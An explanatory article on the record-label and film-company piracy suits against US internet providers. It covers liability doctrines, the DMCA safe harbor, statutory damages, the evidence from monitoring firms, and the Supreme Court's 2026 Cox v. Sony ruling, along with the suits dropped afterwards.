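# The piracy suits against US internet providers that were dropped after Cox v. Sony

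## What happened, and the law behind the suits

From the mid-2010s, American record labels and film companies sued internet service providers (ISPs) over music and films that the providers' customers had pirated. They argued that a provider should pay if it kept a customer online after repeated notices of infringement on that customer's connection. On March 25, 2026, the US Supreme Court rejected the central part of that argument in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, holding that a provider does not become liable merely by selling internet access to people it knows to be infringing. The 9–0 ruling ended a case in which Cox had warned of a possible $1.5 billion verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026).

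Within a month of the Cox ruling, copyright owners dropped three suits against other providers. On April 21 a group of independent film companies ended their case against RCN by joint stipulation, a paper signed by all parties, as the piracy news site TorrentFreak reported in *Filmmakers Drop Piracy Liability Lawsuit Against ISP RCN* (2026). A day later the record labels did the same in their cases against Verizon and Altice USA, a cable company since renamed Optimum. The labels had been seeking $2.6 billion from Verizon and $1.6 billion from Optimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026). All three dismissals were with prejudice, which means the plaintiffs cannot file the same claims again.

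Four more suits of the same kind ended differently, or were still open in the summer of 2026.

| Plaintiffs | Provider | Federal court | Filed | Sum at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record labels (Universal, Warner, Sony, ABKCO) | Verizon | Southern District of New York | July 2024 | Over $2.6 billion | Joint stipulation of dismissal, April 22, 2026 |
| Record labels and music publishers (Warner, Sony) | Altice USA (Optimum) | Eastern District of Texas | December 2023 | Over $1.6 billion | Joint stipulation of dismissal, April 22, 2026 |
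| Record labels (Universal, Warner, Sony) | Grande | Western District of Texas | 2017 | $46.8 million jury award, thrown out on appeal in 2024 | Supreme Court vacated the judgment on April 6, 2026; still open that summer |
| Record labels (Universal, Warner, Sony) | RCN | New Jersey | August 2019 | Unspecified | Still open in late summer 2026 |
| Film companies | RCN | New Jersey | August 2021 | Unspecified | Joint stipulation of dismissal, April 21, 2026 |
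| Film companies | Grande | Texas | 2021 | Potentially millions of dollars | Plaintiffs dropped it in 2023 |
| Film companies | WOW! (WideOpenWest) | Colorado | July 2021 | Up to $56 million | Settlement before trial, about May 2026 |

Grande, a Texas provider, faced two separate suits. The record labels sued in 2017 and won a $46.8 million verdict in 2022. Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away* follows that case up to July 2026. The film companies sued in 2021 and dropped their suit in 2023, with a trial due the next year. TorrentFreak's *Filmmakers Drop Piracy Lawsuit Against Texas Internet Provider* reported at the time that they signed no settlement and that each side paid its own costs. Their withdrawal cannot have been a response to *Cox*, which came more than two years later. It was odd even then, since the labels had already won a similar case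 against the same company, a fact that Complete Music Update's *ISP Grande claims win after film producers drop copyright infringement lawsuit* (2023) pointed out. Only the labels' suit was still pending when the Supreme Court decided *Cox*. On April 6, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) vacated (cancelled) the judgment against Grande and sent the case back to the appeals court.

RCN, a sister company of Grande under the Astound Broadband brand, also faced two suits. The film companies' case ended in April. The labels' case continued, and RCN asked the New Jersey court to dismiss it, as Van der Sar described in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*. According to Van der Sar, the WOW! case ended about a month after the RCN film dismissal. It ended in a settlement, according to TorrentFreak's *Filmmakers and ISP WOW! Settle Piracy Liability Lawsuit Before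 Trial*.

### Why copyright owners turned to the providers

Each of these suits began with an infringement by someone other than the provider. US copyright law gives the creator of a work the exclusive right to copy, adapt, perform and distribute it. Music usually involves two sets of rights, because songwriters commonly transfer theirs to a music publisher and performers to a record company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Examine Liability of Internet Service Providers* (2025). This is why the plaintiffs against Altice included publishers.

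Most of the piracy in dispute took place over BitTorrent, a file-sharing method in which users exchange pieces of a file directly rather than through a central server. Someone who downloads a song this way without permission makes an unlawful copy, and normally distributes the song too, because the software passes pieces on to other users during the download. That person is the direct infringer, and the copyright owner can in principle sue them.

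Suing downloaders in bulk proved awkward. A copyright owner who watches a BitTorrent exchange sees a connection's internet address but no name, so the suits began against anonymous defendants, often thousands at once. In 2011 the film company Nu Image was suing 23,322 alleged pirates of *The Expendables* in a single case. A federal judge in Washington ordered it to drop every anonymous defendant who was not reasonably believed to live in the court's territory. *Piracy lawsuit dropped* (Fordham IPLJ, 2011) reports that the company's lawyers dropped all of them, and Fordham IPLJ expected them to refile. Such suits were still possible after the order, but one cheap case had to be split into many expensive ones. Even a name would not have shown who did the downloading, since many people share connections in households, coffee shops and universities.

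A provider is a much more convenient defendant because it has a known address, can pay a large judgment, and can disconnect the subscriber. The labels stressed that last point against Cox, saying that over two years it had cut off 600,000 subscribers for not paying their bills and 32 for repeat infringement. Cox answered that liability would force "mass evictions" from the internet, including of innocent people who shared a connection with a pirate. Both arguments have some force. Cox's response to unpaid bills shows that it could disconnect people on a large scale, but an unpaid bill identifies the person responsible far better than an infringement notice does.

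The music publisher BMG showed that a suit against a provider could work when a jury awarded it $25 million against Cox. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, later overturned the verdict because of faulty jury instructions, and the two sides settled before a retrial. But the court also denied Cox its main statutory defence. The major labels also sued Grande in 2017, Cox in 2018 and other providers later. Complete Music Update described the film producers' 2021 cases as largely following the same lead.

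### Liability for someone else's infringement

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for an infringement that another person committed. The Copyright Act contains no explicit standard for it, so judges drew on the common law and analogies with patent law to develop two doctrines, contributory and vicarious infringement. The boundary between them is not always clear. Plaintiffs usually pleaded both. When 17 record companies sued RCN in 2019, they alleged that it had "knowingly contributed to, and reaped substantial profits from" its subscribers' piracy, as quoted in JURIST's *Record labels file suit against internet service provider RCN* (2019). The allegation combines the language of contributory infringement (knowing contribution) with that of vicarious infringement (profit).

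**Contributory infringement** rests on helping or encouraging the infringer. Under the test that lower courts applied until 2026, a plaintiff had to prove that

- somebody directly infringed a copyright,
- the defendant knew of it, and
- the defendant induced, caused or materially contributed to it.

"Materially contributed" was the broadest of these terms. A defendant could be liable for knowingly supplying something that substantially helped an infringer, even without encouraging the infringement. Courts had used the doctrine against an advertising agency that knowingly placed advertisements for infringing works, and against the distributor of an unauthorised film that theatres later showed.

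Copyright owners applied this rule to internet providers by arguing that infringement notices gave a provider knowledge of the infringement, and that the provider contributed to it by choosing to keep the subscriber connected. The Fourth Circuit accepted both arguments in *Cox*. It reasoned that after repeated notices, Cox knew particular subscribers were substantially certain to infringe again, and that selling them access anyway was culpable.

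Courts had long described contributory infringement as *intentionally* inducing or encouraging someone else's infringement, but a company that sells the same connection to everyone may tolerate piracy without wanting it. The suits against providers depended on whether knowingly tolerating piracy could count as intent. The Supreme Court ruled that it could not, and a plaintiff must now show that the provider induced the infringement or that its service is tailored to infringement, as summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

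**Vicarious infringement** rests on control and profit. The plaintiff must again prove a direct infringement, and then that

- the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the infringer, and
- the defendant profited directly from the infringement.

Vicarious liability does not require knowledge of the infringement. Courts have held a department store chain liable on this basis for bootleg records that a concessionaire sold in its stores, and the owner of an entertainment venue liable for infringing performances on its stage. Each defendant made money from the infringement and could have stopped it.

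The profit element is the hard one to prove against an internet provider. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee whatever they do online, so it is not obvious that piracy earns the provider anything extra. The labels argued that Cox kept fees it would have lost by disconnecting infringers. The jury in *Cox* found the company liable on both doctrines and awarded $1 billion, but the Fourth Circuit agreed with Cox about the flat fee and reversed the verdict on vicarious liability. It therefore vacated the award and ordered a new trial on damages. The Supreme Court declined the labels' request to review the vicarious liability ruling.

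A refusal to hear an appeal doesn't decide the merits, so *Cox* left the vicarious doctrine as it was. The Fourth Circuit's reading binds only the federal courts in its region, and none of the seven suits in the table was filed there. In 2022 a New Jersey judge let the film companies' vicarious and contributory claims against RCN go forward, as TorrentFreak noted. But the judge was ruling on the complaint, when a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true. The film companies would still have had to prove that RCN made money from the piracy itself.

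### The DMCA safe harbor

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998 as a compromise between copyright owners, who feared copying on a scale they could not police, and technology companies, which feared that the threat of lawsuits would stifle online services. The Act added Section 512 to the copyright statute. This section gives service providers a "safe harbor" that protects them from damages for their users' infringement if the providers meet certain conditions.

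For companies that sell internet access, the condition that caused the trouble concerns repeat infringers, subscribers whose connections are the subject of repeated infringement notices. A provider must adopt a policy of terminating them in appropriate circumstances, and it must "reasonably implement" that policy. (The better-known notice-and-takedown procedure applies to services that store users' files. A company that only carries traffic has nothing to take down.)

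Cox's policy was to "consider" terminating a subscriber after 13 notices within six months. In the BMG case, the Fourth Circuit found that Cox had not applied even this policy consistently or meaningfully, and it cited internal emails as evidence that the company was determined not to terminate anybody. Cox therefore lost the safe harbor. The labels' later suit concerned essentially the same facts, so Cox went to trial without the protection in that case too.

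Losing the safe harbor removes one of a provider's defences but does not make the provider liable. The copyright owner still has to prove contributory or vicarious infringement. Under the explicit terms of the statute, failing to qualify does not count against "any other defense" the provider may have, as the Congressional Research Service observed before the ruling.

People understandably confused the two questions, because much the same evidence was relevant to both under the older test for contributory infringement. Many notices that a provider had ignored could show both that it had no working termination policy and that it knew of the infringement and contributed to it. A provider that lost the safe harbor was therefore much closer to losing the case. *Cox* separated the questions again. The labels argued that the safe harbor would have no effect if providers had no duty to disconnect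 repeat infringers, and the Court answered that a defence to liability cannot itself create liability.

### Statutory damages

The safe harbor mattered because a provider without it could owe large damages. A copyright owner in the United States can seek compensation for actual losses, but these are hard to prove when a song has passed between strangers' computers. The owner can instead seek statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The law lets the court or jury award $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. These damages are counted per work, not per download, so the potential award grows with the number of songs or films on the plaintiffs' list.

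A finding of wilfulness raises the maximum damages fivefold, but the Copyright Act does not define the word. Courts have generally required that the defendant actually knew of the infringing activity, or was reckless or wilfully blind towards the owner's rights. For providers, the dispute was over whose wrongdoing they had to know about. The jury instruction in *Cox* allowed a finding of wilfulness if the company knew that its subscribers were infringing. Cox objected that it should have had to know that its own conduct was unlawful. It argued that contributory liability already required knowledge of the subscribers' infringement, so the Fourth Circuit's approach would expose practically every contributory infringer to the higher maximum, even a company that believed in good faith that it was acting legally. The Supreme Court had agreed to hear that question as well, but the answer could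 no longer affect damages once the Court found that Cox was not liable.

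## How a piracy suit against an internet provider was built and priced

To sue a provider for large damages, a record label needed evidence that subscribers kept infringing after the provider received warnings about them, and a long list of the works they had shared. Monitoring firms produced most of the evidence. MarkMonitor, later renamed OpSec, worked for the labels against Cox and Altice. Its competitor Rightscorp sent the notices used in BMG's case against Cox and the labels' cases against Grande and RCN.

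### From a swarm to a notice

BitTorrent users who are exchanging the same file form a group called a swarm. Their programs have to know one another's IP addresses, the numbers that direct traffic to a particular connection, or the pieces of the file could not reach them. A monitoring firm can therefore join a swarm and see the addresses as any other member would. In their *Plaintiffs’ Original Complaint* (2023) against Altice, Warner and Sony said that OpSec's system connected to a subscriber and confirmed that

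- the subscriber was online,
- the subscriber was running a file-sharing program,
- the program reported having a particular infringing file, and
- the program began to send that file.

The system recognised files by their hash values. A hash value is a string of letters and numbers that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and two different files almost never produce the same one. Once a firm has checked that one copy contains a certain song, it can recognise identical copies without playing them.

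The firm then looks up which provider an address belongs to and emails that provider a notice. OpSec's notices to Altice gave the IP address and the date and time of the infringement. The time matters because a provider can assign the same address to different customers on different days. Only the provider has records showing which account had an address at a given moment, so the labels could document hundreds of infringements by a subscriber without learning who the subscriber was.

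Rightscorp's notices asked the provider to forward them to the customer and included a link for settling the claim for a small sum, such as $30. Judge Stephen Higginson (2024) described this system in *UMG Recordings, Incorporated v. Grande Communications Networks, L.L.C*, a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, on the verdict against Grande. Grande argued that Rightscorp sent so many notices because it hoped to profit from the settlements.

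Grande received more than 1.3 million infringement notices between 2011 and April 2017, along with periodic reports that summarised them. The labels alleged that RCN received more than 5 million, according to Loeb & Loeb's *UMG v. RCN Telecom* (2020). People read few of these notices individually. MarkMonitor generated its notices automatically and sent them to software at Cox called the Cox Abuse Tracking System, according to Haynes Boone's *Federal Jury Slams Cox Communications with $1 Billion Verdict for Copyright Infringement*.

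### From notices to a lawsuit

Lawyers used the notices to select claims as well as to show what a provider knew. Warner and Sony sent Altice over 70,000 notices, but they sued only over works that a subscriber shared after Altice had received several notices about that subscriber. They also limited the claims to the three years before they filed, to stay within the statute of limitations. In the Grande case, about 317,000 of Rightscorp's notices, fewer than a quarter, concerned recordings in the suit.

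This selection strengthened the case against the provider. A provider could plausibly say that it had no reason to act on a single notice, but that was harder to say about an account with dozens. By counting only infringements that came after several warnings, the labels left out the ones a provider could most easily excuse.

At trial, the labels also had to prove that somebody had infringed each work on the list. Rightscorp's notices recorded only that a subscriber's program had signaled that it would distribute a file, so for the case against Grande, the firm went back to the subscribers and downloaded at least one complete copy of every recording. The labels' trade association, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), then ran the downloads through Audible Magic, a program that compares audio files with a database of authentic recordings. An expert for the labels put the program's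 error rate at about one in three billion. Finally, employees of the labels listened to a random sample of fifty downloads.

Grande told the jury that this evidence was unreliable, but the jury disagreed. On appeal, Grande argued more narrowly that the labels had never put the original songs into evidence, so the jury could not compare them with the copies. The Fifth Circuit replied that Audible Magic had already made the comparison.

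Statutory damages depend on the number of works, so further notices about the same song helped show what the provider knew but did not increase the damages the plaintiffs could claim.

### Where the evidence was weak

An IP address identifies a connection, which several people may use. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company sued a subscriber who had received infringement notices and failed to stop other people from using his connection to infringe. Nobody identified the downloaders, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that failing to police a connection did not make the subscriber liable.

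A suit against a provider largely avoided this problem, because the plaintiff only had to show that someone on the connection had infringed. But the uncertainty mattered again when the plaintiff argued that the provider should have disconnected the account. Rightscorp's notices allowed Grande to find the person who paid for the connection, who may have been the infringer, the infringer's parent or the owner of a café. Higginson therefore went further than the evidence in writing that the notices gave Grande the identities of its infringing subscribers.

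Providers also disputed whether the notices were accurate. The checks in the Grande trial are good evidence about the 1,403 recordings on the labels' list, because Rightscorp had downloaded each of them, but weaker evidence about the other notices, for which nobody presented comparable proof. The law professor Eric Goldman objected in *Internet Access Providers Face Contributory Copyright Liability for Subscribers’ Infringements* (2024) that automated senders such as Rightscorp make mistakes and are never held accountable for them. He thinks section 512(f) of the copyright statute, which is supposed to penalise false notices, has failed to do so.

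Warner and Sony answered this objection in the Altice complaint by saying that subscribers who received forwarded notices had not contested them. This is a weak reply, because an innocent subscriber has little reason to dispute a notice that carries no penalty.

In October 2020, RCN countersued the labels, the RIAA and Rightscorp over their notices under California's unfair competition law. It alleged that they had destroyed the evidence behind millions of accusations, Complete Music Update reported. It also alleged that the sheer number of notices left providers to choose between cutting off every accused customer and facing a lawsuit. RCN further complained that Rightscorp ignored its rules requiring notices to have an electronic signature and follow a specific format.

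In April 2022, Judge Michael Shipp dismissed the countersuit with prejudice in *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. RCN Telecom Services, LLC*, without deciding whether the notices were accurate. California law required RCN to show that the conduct it complained of had cost it money or property. RCN pointed to staff time, system upgrades and legal fees. Shipp had found these losses insufficient in June 2021 and allowed RCN to try again, but he found the amended version insufficient too. In his view, RCN had inflicted the costs of handling notices on itself, because no law obliged it to have a policy on repeat infringers and it had written its own rules to qualify for the DMCA safe harbor. Nor did any law require Rightscorp to follow RCN's preferred format. Shipp also found that RCN had not supplied facts to show that the destruction of evidence harmed it.

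The reasoning is sound as a reading of the California statute, but it somewhat overstates how free RCN was to choose. A provider without a termination policy gave up its main protection against damages. In December 2020, a federal court in Florida had already dismissed another provider's countersuit over allegedly false notices, according to WIPR's *Record labels defeat ISP’s ‘false piracy notices’ countersuit* (2021). These attempts to hold the senders liable for their notices failed, but providers could still attack the notices as a defence at trial, as Grande did.

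### Where the billions came from

The sums in the headlines were maximums. The labels multiplied the number of works on their list by $150,000, the limit per work for wilful infringement. At that rate, $2.6 billion implies about 17,300 works and $1.6 billion about 10,700.

Both figures match the court papers. *Exhibit A* (2024), the list of recordings in the Verizon case, ends at number 17,335. At $150,000 per recording, that comes to $2,600,250,000. The Altice complaint gave no total, but its two lists covered over 6,700 sound recordings and 4,000 compositions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony, Warner hit US internet provider Altice with $1.6bn lawsuit* (2023). At the same rate, about 10,700 works come to $1.605 billion.

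The Verizon list also shows how a large catalogue increases the potential damages. Of its 127 entries crediting Beyoncé, four are versions of "Beautiful Liar": the original, a Spanish version, a live video and a club remix. If a court counted each as a separate work, those four could cost Verizon $600,000. Verizon could have contested such entries at trial, since the statute treats all the parts of a "derivative work", such as a remix, as one work.

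A jury can choose any amount within the legal range, and the maximum is 200 times the minimum. The table applies the main limits to four cases.

| Defendant | Works | Minimum ($750 each) | Maximum if not wilful ($30,000 each) | Maximum if wilful ($150,000 each) | Jury award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 17,335 | $13 million | $520 million | $2.6 billion | No trial |
| Altice (Warner and Sony) | About 10,700 | $8 million | $321 million | $1.6 billion | No trial |
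| Cox (Sony and others) | Just over 10,000 | $7.5 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Grande (record labels) | 1,403 | $1.1 million | $42.1 million | $210 million | $46.8 million |

The two jury awards differed greatly in size, only partly because they covered different numbers of works. The Cox jury awarded nearly $100,000 per work, while the Grande jury awarded $33,333 per recording, about a third as much. Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026) describes the Cox figure as the amount per instance of infringement, but the jury counted works. The music companies said they had found more than 160,000 instances, which would make the award at most $6,250 per instance.

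Both juries found the infringement wilful, which affected Cox's damages far more than Grande's. Without that finding, Grande could still have been ordered to pay up to $42.1 million, only $4.7 million less than the actual award. Cox could not have been ordered to pay much more than $300 million, so the finding accounted for roughly $700 million of its verdict. That helps explain why Cox asked the Supreme Court to review the definition of wilfulness as well as liability.

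At the per-work rate awarded in Grande, the works listed in the Verizon suit would have produced an award of about $578 million, and at the Cox rate about $1.7 billion. These verdicts suggest that the headline figure was a poor estimate of what a plaintiff would win, even after a finding of wilfulness, though two verdicts are too few to predict another.

### Whether an album is one work

The total damages also depend on what counts as a work. The trial judge in the Grande case treated each of the 1,403 recordings as a separate work. In October 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld the finding that Grande was liable but threw out the damages, because many of the recordings came from the same albums and should not have been counted separately.

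Higginson relied on the Copyright Act's section on statutory damages, under which "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work constitute one work". The labels conceded that an album is a compilation, and their copyright registrations were further evidence. Many gave the album's title as the title of the work, and some carried the description "Compilation of sound recordings". The court concluded that a label could collect only one award per album, no matter how many of its songs subscribers had shared.

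Suppose a label sues over 30 recordings: all twelve songs on each of two albums, and six songs that it released only as singles. That is 30 works if each song counts separately, but eight under the Fifth Circuit's rule, because each album counts as one work.

| Award per work | 30 works (each song counts) | 8 works (each album counts once) |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $22,500 | $6,000 |
| $33,333 (the Grande rate) | $999,990 | $266,664 |
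| $150,000 | $4.5 million | $1.2 million |

The rule lowers the maximum award but does not guarantee a smaller one. A jury that thought $1 million was the right total could still reach it by awarding $125,000 for each of the eight works.

Grande counted only 662 eligible works and asked the Fifth Circuit to reduce the $46.8 million award to $22,066,446, or $33,333 per work. The court refused, partly because Grande had never presented that count to the trial court and no jury had decided which recordings were eligible. It ordered a new trial on damages instead. A second jury could still have awarded $46.8 million for 662 works by setting damages at about $70,600 per work, well below the legal maximum for wilful infringement.

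Other appeals courts read the law differently. Five of them, including the Ninth Circuit, ask whether each part of a compilation has independent economic value, and a song that people can buy or stream separately usually does. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, looks at how the copyright owner issued the material. It has allowed separate awards for songs released as singles even when they also appeared on albums. If the label in the example had also released three of its album tracks as singles, the Second Circuit's approach would probably raise the count from eight to eleven.

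The labels asked the Fifth Circuit to follow the majority. According to Complete Music Update (2024), they argued that a work is any piece of expression that its owner sells individually, and that labels now sell every track individually as a download or stream. The Copyright Alliance, a trade group that supported the labels, added that the album rule would threaten the livelihoods of some copyright owners. Labels do sell tracks individually, but the statute has no exception for parts that sell well on their own, and the court told the labels to take their policy arguments to Congress.

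The ruling also threatened the Altice claim, because Warner and Sony had sued in Texas, where the Fifth Circuit's decisions bind the federal trial courts. Grande's count would have cut the number of recordings in its own case by slightly more than half. If the same proportion applied to the 6,700 recordings on the Altice list, and the 4,000 compositions still counted separately, the maximum would fall from $1.6 billion to about $1.1 billion. This is a rough estimate, since the two lists may contain different proportions of album tracks. The Verizon case was in New York, where the Second Circuit's approach was more favourable to the labels.

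When the Supreme Court vacated the Grande judgment in 2026, it also cancelled the album ruling. But *Cox* concerned only liability, so the disagreement between the appeals courts remains.

### What the threat was worth in settlements

Even a provider that expected to win had reason to fear such a claim. If a company sued over the Verizon list put its chance of losing at one in five and expected a jury to award damages at the Grande rate, its expected loss would be about $116 million before legal fees. A cautious board might pay more than that to settle, because the jury could award several times as much. Goldman called the potential damages existential for providers.

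BMG's case against Cox showed early on that a verdict could be valuable even if it failed on appeal. The $25 million award of 2015 was overturned, but Cox still faced a retrial without the safe harbor. In 2018 it settled for a sum that Music Business Worldwide's *Music companies hit internet service operator Altice USA* reported as "substantial". The major labels won their $1 billion verdict against Cox in 2019.

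BMG, Universal and the music company Concord then sued Altice. Their complaint listed over 7,000 works, enough for maximum damages of more than $1 billion. The Texas court allowed the case to proceed in May 2023, and in February 2024 the Fourth Circuit upheld Cox's contributory liability. Altice settled with the BMG group on July 1, 2024. It gave no reason, but the timing suggests that the Fourth Circuit's decision may have influenced it. In a financial filing quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Altice settles $1bn copyright infringement lawsuit with music industry giants* (2024), Altice said it had set aside money for the settlement but did not give the amount. Frontier, another provider, settled two piracy disputes in 2025.

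The settlement with BMG did not protect Altice from Warner and Sony, which owned different copyrights and had filed their own suit seven months earlier. The court papers do not show that Altice agreed to pay. The *Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), dated August 14, ended the case and required each side to bear its own costs, expenses and attorney fees. Such a clause covers only the expense of the litigation, so a defendant may still have paid the plaintiffs under a separate, confidential agreement.

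## What the Supreme Court decided in Cox v. Sony

The labels sued Cox over music that its subscribers shared in 2013 and 2014. In the Fourth Circuit's ruling on Cox's appeal, Judge Rushing (2024) wrote that MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 infringement notices in that period and that Cox terminated 32 subscribers for breaking its acceptable use policy. Cox took no action on the first notice about a subscriber. It responded to later notices with email warnings and then temporary suspensions. Cox eventually accepted no more than 600 notices a day from the labels' trade association, and it restarted the count for any subscriber it had terminated and then reinstated. Someone at Cox wrote that one customer would "likely fail again" but should get another chance, and noted that he paid $317.63 a month.

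Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices, and Justice Clarence Thomas repeated that figure in the Supreme Court's decision, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The figure is consistent with the labels' count of 32 terminations, because most subscribers could have stopped after a warning while Cox kept serving nearly everyone who ignored one. The labels focused on the more persistent subscribers, claiming only for accounts that had drawn at least three notices.

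### From the verdict to the Supreme Court

The trial judge ruled that the notices proved Cox knew of the infringement, so the jury that awarded the labels $1 billion in 2019 did not have to decide that question. On appeal, Cox argued that a notice about past infringement does not show that the same subscriber will infringe again. Rushing refused to consider this argument because Cox had not made it in the trial court. The appeal on contributory infringement therefore depended on whether Cox had materially contributed to its subscribers' infringement.

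Rushing held that the jury could reasonably find that Cox had contributed to the infringement. Subscribers could not have shared the files without a connection, and Cox kept supplying one to people it expected to infringe again. Rushing wrote that lending a friend a hammer is innocent, but it is a crime if the lender knows that the friend will use it to break into a cash machine. The underlying rule came from Motz (2018), in *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated*, the Fourth Circuit's decision in the earlier suit, which held that a company intends infringement if it makes a sale knowing that infringement is substantially certain to follow.

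The comparison to lending a burglar a hammer is imperfect because the lender knows who the burglar is and that he plans a burglary, whereas Cox learned from a notice only which account somebody had used.

Each side asked the Supreme Court to review the part of the ruling it had lost. The Court asked the federal government for its views, and in May 2025 Sauer, Roth and colleagues (2025) supported Cox on both petitions in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*. They warned that the Fourth Circuit's rule could make an electric utility liable for failing to cut off a customer who had used the supply unlawfully. They also pointed out that the appeals courts disagreed. The Ninth and Fifth Circuits asked whether a company that knew of specific infringing material had failed to take "simple measures" against it, a question that nobody had put to the Cox jury.

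On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court agreed to hear Cox's appeal and declined to hear the labels'. It heard argument on December 1. *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* (Mann, 2026) says the justices were so sceptical of the award at the argument that their ruling the following March surprised nobody who had watched.

### Two ways to prove intent

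Thomas wrote for seven of the nine justices. They held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe, and that a copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that

- the provider induced the infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or
- the provider's service is tailored to infringement, because it is not capable of "substantial" or "commercially significant" noninfringing uses.

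The list does not include the material contribution test. The law professor Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that appeals courts had used this test for over 50 years. Thomas dropped it without discussing their decisions.

The part of the test about tailored services comes from *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which Universal and Disney sued Sony for selling the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because owners used it to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four because people could also use a Betamax lawfully, to record a broadcast and watch it later. Some copyright owners welcomed this, including the major sports leagues and the children's television host Mister Rogers, and the Court considered it fair use even when the owner objected. The test concerns what a product is capable of, so a product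 can pass it even if many buyers infringe.

Inducement comes from *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (Souter, 2005). Grokster and StreamCast distributed file-sharing software that had lawful uses, and the Ninth Circuit thought that the Betamax decision protected them. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because there was other evidence that the companies wanted people to infringe. They had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that a court order had shut down. They had not tried to filter out infringing files, and their advertising income grew as people used the software more. Souter cautioned that the missing filters would not have been enough on their own.

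Thomas also relied on *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), in which a film company had made an unlicensed version of *Ben Hur* and advertised it to theatres. The Court held the company liable because of the advertising. It distinguished the company from a seller who merely knows or supposes that a buyer intends an unlawful use.

These cases support Thomas's view that knowledge alone does not prove intent, but they give weaker support to his view that a plaintiff can prove intent in only two ways. To justify that limit, Thomas reasoned that Congress usually creates secondary liability expressly and the Copyright Act does not mention it, so the Court should not extend it beyond its precedents. He added that patent law recognises the same two forms of liability.

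Ochoa was unconvinced. The patent rules are in a different statute, and Congress wrote the Copyright Act of 1976 expecting judges to go on developing secondary liability. Thomas took most of his wording for both parts of the test from Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Grokster*, but she wrote for only three justices and did not say these were the only routes to liability.

Ochoa also objected that Thomas had ignored the difference between a product and a service. Once Sony had sold a Betamax, it had no further dealings with the buyer and could not tell which buyers would infringe. Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could learn which accounts people were misusing.

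Thomas did not answer this serious objection, but Sauer and colleagues had suggested an answer based on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). In that case, victims of a terrorist attack accused social media companies of knowingly letting ISIS use their platforms. Like Cox, the platforms provided a continuing service, and the Supreme Court held that failing to remove ISIS did not amount to aiding the attack. It found that communications providers have no common-law duty to cut off customers after discovering that they are using the service for illegal ends. *Taamneh* concerned a different statute, but it would have given Thomas better support on this point than the Betamax case.

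### Why the usual allegation fails

The contributory claims against providers were based on the allegation that the provider kept serving customers it knew were infringing. Under the Fourth Circuit's rule, if a subscriber's account had drawn twenty notices and the provider had done nothing, a jury could have held the provider liable for the next song somebody shared on that account.

The allegation does not establish inducement, because it describes no act of encouragement. The provider gives this subscriber the same connection as everyone else, and failing to prevent infringement is different from encouraging it. Cox had a better defence than the provider in the example because it had warned subscribers, suspended their service and sometimes terminated it, all of which Thomas treated as evidence that Cox discouraged infringement.

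The message about the $317.63 customer suggests that Cox would tolerate infringement to keep a subscriber's fee. It does not show that Cox intended its customers to infringe, because the company would have collected the same fee from a subscriber who stopped. The labels had also told the Fourth Circuit that Cox advertised its speeds by how quickly a customer could download songs. But people download songs lawfully too, so this was much weaker evidence of promoting infringement than Grokster's pursuit of Napster users. Thomas concluded that the labels had produced no evidence that Cox promoted infringement.

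The allegation also does not show that the service is tailored to infringement, because this part of the test concerns the service, not the individual customer. An internet connection has lawful uses even if the provider sells it to someone who pirates music. The labels presented evidence that over 99% of peer-to-peer use on Cox's network was infringing. But peer-to-peer activity made up only about 13% of the network's traffic, so by these figures about 87% of the traffic was unrelated to file-sharing.

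More notices would not help a plaintiff meet either part of the test, because they show only that the provider knew more. Thomas did not mention the "simple measures" rule, but it has the same weakness, since it based liability on knowledge and a failure to act, which he held were not enough.

### The concurrence and the safe harbor

All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote a separate opinion, which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. They accepted that contributory infringement requires intent and that Cox had neither induced infringement nor tailored its service to it, but they objected to making inducement and tailoring the only grounds for liability. Sotomayor pointed out that the *Grokster* Court had expressly left room for other "rules of fault-based liability derived from the common law". Thomas did not address that passage.

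Sotomayor would have left open liability for aiding and abetting, which means intentionally helping someone else commit a wrong. A court can sometimes infer this intent from what the helper knew. For example, if someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, the law can treat the giver as intending the shooting, even if the giver did not want it.

In Sotomayor's view, Cox did not know enough for a court to draw that inference. Three notices about a family home might show that somebody would probably use the connection to infringe again, but not whether the infringer was a particular member of the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Identifying the infringer was even harder in hospitals, military bases and university housing. Cox also sold connections to smaller regional providers, each with thousands of customers.

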